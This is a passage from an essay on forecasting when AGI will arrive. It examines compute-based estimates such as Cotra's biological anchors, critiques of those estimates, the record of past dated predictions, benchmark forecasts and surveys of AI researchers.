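The other version of the argument involves rerunning evolution inside a computer, and forecasters can at least estimate the computing power this would take. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵. To simulate a billion years of those neurons within one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. (The low-end inputs they list multiply to about 10³⁴, not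 10³¹.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would reach only 10³¹.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. They would not need to evolve immune systems, and they could select directly for intelligence, while nature often selects for other traits. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might save 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, but had no good way to tell which. At the pace they assumed, the difference between saving 5 factors of ten and saving 25 is 134 years.

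### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate dates from facts about brains. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when somebody could afford it. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. It replaces the question of when researchers will have the right ideas with one about measurable quantities.

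Her lowest and highest anchors are simple to work out. The figures below count operations in total, not per second.

- **A lifetime:** a brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second (close to Joe Carlsmith's central estimate) × 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, of growing up = 10²⁴ operations.
- **Evolution:** about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons × 10²⁵ operations a second in all the animals alive at a typical moment = 10⁴¹ operations.

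For the second figure, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm. She multiplied 10²¹ worms by 10,000 operations a second each.

The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but at recent rates, growth in computing would cover that range in two to three decades. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, computation increases tenfold every 1.43 years and by a factor of 10¹⁷ in about 24 years. At fourfold it would take 28 years, and at sixfold 22. This makes the method attractive, because a forecaster can be very unsure how much computation AGI needs and still get a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as the growth lasts. If computation only doubled every two years, the same increase would take 113 years.

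The largest training runs have already passed the lifetime figure of about 10²⁴ operations. Developers rarely publish their totals, so outsiders estimate them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post, includes a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's estimates, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-4.5 at more than 10²⁶. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, they are now near 10²⁷, a thousand times the lifetime figure. That projection relies on a second-hand number, but even GPT-4 was well past the lifetime figure and did not transform the world.

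Cotra expected this. She thought computers would learn much less efficiently than brains, so she multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, which gives 10²⁷. One reason was that AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Evolution may also give babies useful assumptions, such as ones about faces or solid objects, that a machine would have to learn. And human imitations of things found in nature tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as the originals. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, but at fivefold annual growth it delays the date by only about four years.

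She also cut the lowest values, because if a run of 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations were enough, some rich company would probably have done it already. That raised the lifetime median to about 10²⁸.

Cotra gave more weight to three anchors based on artificial neural networks. They assume a network somewhat larger than a brain and differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience the network needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback is immediate when the task is guessing the next word, but may take a year or more when the task is running a company. She called the horizon her biggest uncertainty. A sixth anchor uses the amount of information in the human genome.

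| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, in operations | Years after 10²⁴, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child's learning, adjusted as above | 10²⁸ | 6 |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 10 |
| Genome | A network as compact as human DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 14 |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 15 |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 20 |
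| Evolution | All the nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 24 |

The medians in the table are Cotra's and assume 2020 methods. The years are a simple conversion that ignores later improvements in method. Her own model included both these improvements and limits on spending, and its combined median was around 2050.

Cotra put the chance that transformative AI would need more computation than the evolution anchor at about 10%, so the anchor serves as a rough upper bound, but it may be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions it because animals evolved in a world that already existed, whereas a programmer would have to simulate one. Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect is another reason for doubt. The figure of 10⁴¹ is the computation for one run of evolution, on a planet where it produced intelligence. If that happens on only one in a million planets with life,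 rerunning evolution until it succeeded would be expected to take about a million times as much computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered Cotra in 2021 with a fictional dialogue that opens in 1988, the year Moravec published a forecast of human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec based his forecast on the brain's computing power and the steady improvement of computers. By 2010 computers were as fast as he had thought necessary, but human-level AI had not arrived.

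Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much researchers understand about intelligence, and how much computing power they need at any given level of understanding. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but he thought people know almost nothing about the third. Better understanding reduces the computation needed, so AGI does not require a fixed amount. He also thought operations in brains and in chips were poor substitutes for each other. A neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of things one after another. He was confident that AGI would come eventually, and equally confident that calculations based on computing power could not predict when.

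*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) raises a similar objection, which applies if the brain learns by a different method from today's neural networks. In that case, companies lack a transformative model trained with 10²⁴ operations because nobody knows the method, so the absence of such a model is no evidence that 10²⁴ is too few. The thousandfold correction would also be a mistake, because a machine that learned like a brain would not need thousands of lifetimes of experience. Once somebody found the method, industrial versions could plausibly follow within ten years and cost under $10 million to train. The date would then depend on when somebody finds the method, which a graph of computing power can't show.

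Cotra's model allowed for better methods by letting the required computation fall over time. The disagreement is over whether that fall is smooth enough to extrapolate or comes in jumps that can't be predicted from trends. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, her former colleague Holden Karnofsky called her forecast the one he found most informative. He defended it as a way to put bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. That use is more modest and better, provided that the upper bound holds.

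Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Cotra's model with what happened next. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. But she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and later estimates that Alexander uses put the gain at about 200%, or a tripling. Overall, she expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase would take 18 years at her rate but less than ten at the actual rate.

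She had based the efficiency figure mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist pointed out the weakness at the time, almost as an aside.

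With the newer growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030. A rough calculation from Cotra's anchors gives similar dates. If methods have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, a run of 10²⁷ operations today is equivalent to nearly 10³⁰ operations with 2020 methods. If effective computation then grows 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the medium-horizon median in about 2031 and the long-horizon median in about 2034.

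Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sees no sign so far of the kind of upheaval he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. Progress has mostly come from more computation and steady refinement. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would arrive before 2050 even if existing methods were too slow, because people would find new ones. Alexander says Yudkowsky was broadly right about the direction of Cotra's error.

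*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit than that. Rough estimates work well when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because some of the errors cancel. A chain of five such guesses is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no connection with what it is meant to measure, the answer is worthless, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if they all have this fault. The post's example is the worms, since the thinking done by individual nematodes has no obvious bearing on how hard intelligence is to build. Alexander replies that Cotra could have dropped the extreme anchors and kept only the middle one, and her date would barely have moved.

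They also disagree about whether the upheaval has already happened. Since 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them compute for longer on each question. According to the post, GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, some of the recent progress came from a source that Cotra's model did not measure. Alexander agrees that the change was real but thinks it was too small to matter over a dozen factors of ten.

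Nobody can yet say which of them is right about the date, because AGI has not arrived. When Alexander calls Cotra's median twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what other forecasters now think. People can measure the growth rates every year, and Cotra was clearly wrong about those. But nobody can check in the same way whether AGI takes 10²⁸ operations or 10⁴¹, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the link between matching a brain's computation and reaching AGI is an undemonstrated assumption.

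## How accurate have dated predictions about AI been?

Since 1950, people have made long-range predictions of when machines would become intelligent. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and nearly all of those were too early. In the last few years, forecasters have also made short-range predictions about things anyone can look up a year or two later, such as exam scores and company revenues. Most of these predicted that progress would come later than it did.

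### Turing's two dates

Turing's 1950 paper contains a prediction precise enough to check. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He thought the machine would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them.

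Home computers had that much storage by 2000, but no program was convincing, and people still argued about whether machines could think. The clearest success came in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants mistook it for the person in 73% of games and identified it correctly in 27%. They mistook Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, for the person in 56%.

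So Turing was about 25 years too early. He also underestimated the storage. The version of LLaMa-3.1 in the experiment consists of 405 billion numbers. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up more than 6,000 times the storage he predicted.

Turing set a fairly low standard, though. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns whatever the user types into a question. Participants mistook it for the person 23% of the time, only seven points short of the 30% that Turing's prediction requires.

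In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing gave a much longer figure of "at least 100 years" before a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. Proudfoot concludes that he never predicted a machine would pass his test around 2000. The two figures are compatible, since fooling three average people in ten for five minutes is much easier than withstanding a long examination by someone who knows what to ask. Nobody has shown that a machine can withstand such an examination, so Turing's longer prediction is still unsettled.

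### The first AI researchers

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they announced the predictions at a meeting in 1957 and published them the following year. The first, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would take seriously. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

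The prediction about chess came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. If that theorem counts as important, the prediction about mathematics came true nearly thirty years late. The prediction about music is hard to score without agreeing on which critics to ask, and the one about psychology never came true.

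Simon is better known for writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for this prediction, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser thinks writers often exaggerate the prediction, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face service.

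That context matters less than it seems to. Simon was making an economic point, that people may keep jobs machines could do because the machines are more useful elsewhere. But he still wrote that machines would be able to do any work "technologically", and in 1985 they were far from able to.

In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". If he meant his own lifetime, that had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation later, in the mid-1990s, computers could play chess at the highest level but could not understand a children's story.

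The most extreme prediction from the period may have been fabricated. In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying there would be a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a letter denouncing the article and, in an interview published in 1997, called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach, who called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon for months without help, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

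Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser could not find either man saying anything like this before 1977, so it is unclear what Minsky believed in 1970.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, gave a margin of error with some of his predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to lead an "explosive development in science" in 1978. In 1970 he predicted a machine far beyond any human intellect by 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without the machines he predicted, so his ranges were too early and much too narrow.

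The famous predictions all come from a few unusually hopeful people. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% after more than fifty. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, but the third and largest group could still be right.

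Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level machines after about 1973, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. This contradicts the claim, which people sometimes make, that AI researchers have always promised such machines in twenty years. When money and excitement returned in the early 1980s, the promises were mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, such as choosing the parts for a customer's computer order.

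### Kurzweil, Hinton and Musk

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept for decades to his prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", as quoted in a 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that it would happen. The rules require each of three judges to interview the machine and three human rivals for two hours apiece. The five-minute chats in the 2025 experiment don't meet this standard, so the bet is still open.

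Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a narrower prediction. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

In 2025, four years after the first deadline, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. If they had followed Hinton's advice, they would now be short of radiologists. AI programs can match or beat specialists at spotting particular problems in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and decide which scans a patient needs. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

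Elon Musk's dates have moved in both directions. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, lists them:

| When Musk said it | What he predicted | His date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms humans at everything | About 2030 to 2040 |
| 2024 | AI is smarter than any individual human | End of 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI is smarter than any human | Possibly by the end of 2026 |
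| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Mehta describes this as a timeline that keeps shrinking, but it shrank only between 2017 and 2024. Since then, the predicted date has moved two or three years later in about two and a half years. The wording also changes, and "beat all fields" could mean almost anything. The prediction for 2025 failed on any ordinary reading, since the best systems of that year could not keep learning from experience as people do. His first and most cautious range could still prove correct, and may turn out to be his most accurate.

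Long-range predictions have also overestimated how long progress would take. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in 2023 that he had once expected anything remotely like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, and that recent systems had shaken this belief. People rarely collect statements like these, perhaps because saying that something will take centuries doesn't seem like a prediction at the time.

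### A database of 95 dates

Well-chosen quotations can support almost any conclusion, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to work from a systematic collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 statements about AI from 1950 onwards, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

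The statements came in many forms, so Armstrong turned each into a single year. He used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, and the stated year if it gave the year by which the chance of human-level AI reached 50%. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about systems somewhat below or above human level.

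The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasting. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. The other joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had some support. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%).

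They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that neither group's predictions looked different from the 15 that had already failed. This fits what psychologists know about how expertise depends on feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right and can adjust, but someone who predicts AGI in twenty years may retire before finding out.

But the comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how people had reached their predictions, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. That label seemed to cover both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had it, the same as the supposed number of experts. Kurzweil, Good and Hans Moravec each appeared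 in both groups, so some of the resemblance between experts and non-experts came from counting the same people as both.

Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasters into new groups. Among people who worked specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Only 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of the others'. After the correction, forecasters therefore still tended to pick a date about two decades away, but the tendency was strongest among AGI researchers. They may know more about the subject, but they may also have chosen it because they already thought AGI was close.

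AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of researchers, cleaned the data further. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. It also recorded separately the latest year by which a predictor considered AI unlikely and the earliest year by which they considered it likely, because someone who says there will be no AI by 2080 thinks it is less likely than not by then but hasn't said when it will come. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively.

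The new version again showed almost no relation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members. AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. People who volunteer a date in public are more likely to have something exciting to say than people who answer when asked.

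AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also rejected the comparison with failed predictions. If half of all forecasters in 1980 had said AI was ten years away and the other half had said fifty, then by 2012 every ten-year prediction would have failed and no fifty-year prediction would have, so the failures would give a misleading picture of what people said in 1980. If failed predictions resemble the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then recent forecasters must be choosing different waits from earlier ones.

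AI Impacts found little difference in how far ahead people looked when it compared predictions from before and after 2000, its preferred comparison. This is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much over time, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. However, the six oldest predictions, all from before 1980, each gave a wait shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

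The database supports the view that the earliest forecasters were unusually hopeful, but this finding rests on only six predictions. It cannot show whether later forecasters were too hopeful, because about half of the dates have not arrived. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that volunteered statements are less than a decade too early, and that statements from groups selected for optimism are about two decades too early. The predicted dates differ by decades, so individual dates must often be wrong by that much, but this doesn't make the collection useless. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, most will be wrong, but the middle guess may be quite good.

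### Short-range forecasts

Forecasters get feedback much sooner if they predict something measurable a year or two ahead. Many such forecasts are about benchmarks, standard sets of problems used to compare AI systems.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. On the last day of June 2022 Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected that much progress to take nearly four years, and it took less than one. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but overestimated progress in making image-recognition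 systems resist deliberately misleading pictures.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and specialists in fields including AI. One question was when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the AI specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%.

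One such result, like Fermi's 10%, would not show that the superforecasters judged probabilities badly. But the institute later scored four AI benchmark questions from the tournament. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four questions wrong, so these were not four independent failures. Still, the people who knew the technology did better here than the superforecasters, who built their reputation mainly on forecasting politics and world events.

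The institute's standing panel, LEAP, began making forecasts in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared several of the panel's forecasts with the results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it rather less. His own forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but several were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it had reached 94% by September. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his ranges and two were much too low.

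Todd traces some of his errors to the way he read the scores. If scores are doubling at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. But it looks like almost no improvement, and forecasters who expect another two points will be far too low. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend.

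*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, described month by month how AI might become superhuman within about three years. Many readers thought this was absurdly fast. Todd reports that the group later graded the scenario and found that actual progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. At that rate, developments the scenario places 18 months ahead would take 20 to 26 months. That is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but the group was grading its own work and could check only the early part, before the scenario's AI systems start to speed up AI research dramatically.

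| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Score on MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | AI specialists, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
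| Score on FrontierMath | Todd, 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
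| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Forecasters most underestimated AI's progress in original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd counts this as a probable success but notes that checking it could take several years. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast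 "pure fantasy".

Company leaders did surprisingly well in Todd's comparison. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. This correction is useful for short-term predictions but gives very little guidance for longer ones, because a factor of up to three would turn a prediction of AGI in five years into a range of five to fifteen years.

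Todd has an interest in the conclusion, since he has long argued that AGI may come soon. The timing of his scoring also matters, because nobody can be sure that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too high until the year is over, while one that was too low may be exposed months earlier. A tally made in October therefore includes more of the underestimates. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. Timing can't explain the whole pattern, because the forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low, and their dates had passed when Steinhardt scored them.

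### Why progress on benchmarks does not date AGI

Until AGI arrives, the only predictions anyone can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2045 and that forecasters have spread their guesses evenly on both sides of that year. In 2026, every prediction that could be scored would still have been too early. The long list of failures is therefore weaker evidence of a general bias toward early dates than it seems. Simon, Minsky and Good were still badly wrong, because their dates passed decades ago.

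The two sets of errors also came from different kinds of prediction. Simon and Good had to guess how far away human-level AI was when nobody knew how to build it. Steinhardt's forecasters had to guess how quickly a known method would improve. Armstrong and Sotala call progress of the first kind "insight" and progress of the second kind "grind", and they think people are fairly good at predicting grind. The forecasts in the table suggest that people have lately been too cautious even about grind, but that doesn't show how far away human-level AI is.

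The distinction between problems that need insight and those that need only hard work may be weaker than it was in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of something nobody could put a date on. A mathematician working with Claude has now reportedly produced one. If AI systems can supply new ideas as well as hard work, the missing steps towards AGI might come faster than the history of the field suggests. But mathematics has an unusual advantage, because a computer can check a proof.

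Training works best where a machine can check the answers, and benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would improve just as much at work that is hard to judge. During 2025 it became clear that this was not happening. Much of what people do for a living is hard to judge, including managing staff and deciding what is worth working on.

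Many of the first AI researchers thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method that was of little use for anything else. Today's systems are far more general, so high scores on several benchmarks are better evidence of broad ability than a chess title was. But researchers choose benchmark problems partly because they are easy to mark, which leaves out many of the abilities in any definition of AGI.

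A benchmark also becomes less informative with age. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release, and that answers to many widely used tests have leaked into AI systems' training data. A rising score may then show only that developers have prepared their systems for the test.

Forecasts of wider economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and so far there has been none. A forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated AI's mathematics scores and been about right on the economy in the same year. If AGI means a system that can do most people's jobs, it isn't clear whether the record on test scores or the record on the economy is the better guide to when it will arrive.

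A forecaster's expected date for AGI can move later even as AI reaches particular milestones sooner than expected. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that one *AI 2027* author's median date for AGI was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025. It moved to 2033 by July, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow people's work down, and to 2035 by November. Between April and November, AI also reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics, five to ten years earlier than participants in the forecasting tournament had expected.

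## What do surveys of experts say, and how far can they be trusted?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, respondents gave HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. They gave full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that machines could do every job, a 50% chance only by 2098. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

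### Fifty years of surveys

Donald Michie's 1972 poll is one of the oldest surveys on the subject. Its median answer was between 1992 and 2022, which was too early.

Other groups have been too cautious about particular abilities. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire that 21 people filled in at a 2009 conference on AGI. The respondents were enthusiasts, but their median date for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds was 2030. Language models were passing much harder exams years before that.

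Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. They introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much more demanding target. Sarma and colleagues report AI Impacts' numbers under the older definition, which makes the surveyed researchers look more pessimistic than they were.

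AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to take its surveys in 2016 and 2022, and added four more conferences and journals in 2023. The results below come from Grace and colleagues for its first three surveys and from Portfolio for the fourth.

| Survey | Who answered | Target | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | A computer with adult human intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
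| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI researchers (259 on HLMI) | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2042; 2098 |
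| LEAP, April–May 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059, and small corrections to its data later moved it to 2060.

The last row of the table is surprising because the LEAP panel gave a later date for AGI than AI Impacts' latest respondents gave for HLMI. The panel's AGI should arrive first, since it doesn't have to do physical work and can cost up to five times as much as a person. The panel also answered more than a year later, when AI systems were better. One likely reason for the later date is that the surveys asked different people. AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research, whereas the panel's experts also include economists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

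Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, combines its users' predictions into a single median. Its main question on AGI is when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from instructions, do well on an exam covering many academic subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. A system could meet all these conditions and still be worse than people at many jobs, so the Metaculus date can be earlier than the one for HLMI even if both groups of forecasters expect the same pace of progress.

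### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than the years people give, because a few enormous answers would distort an average of years. In 2023 it asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of FAOL to reach 10%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the median answer was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000.

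The analysts fit a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose only two people answer. Ana thinks the chance of HLMI will reach 50% in 10 years, and Ben thinks this will take 50.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
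|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Average of their curves | about 6 | 20 | about 80 |

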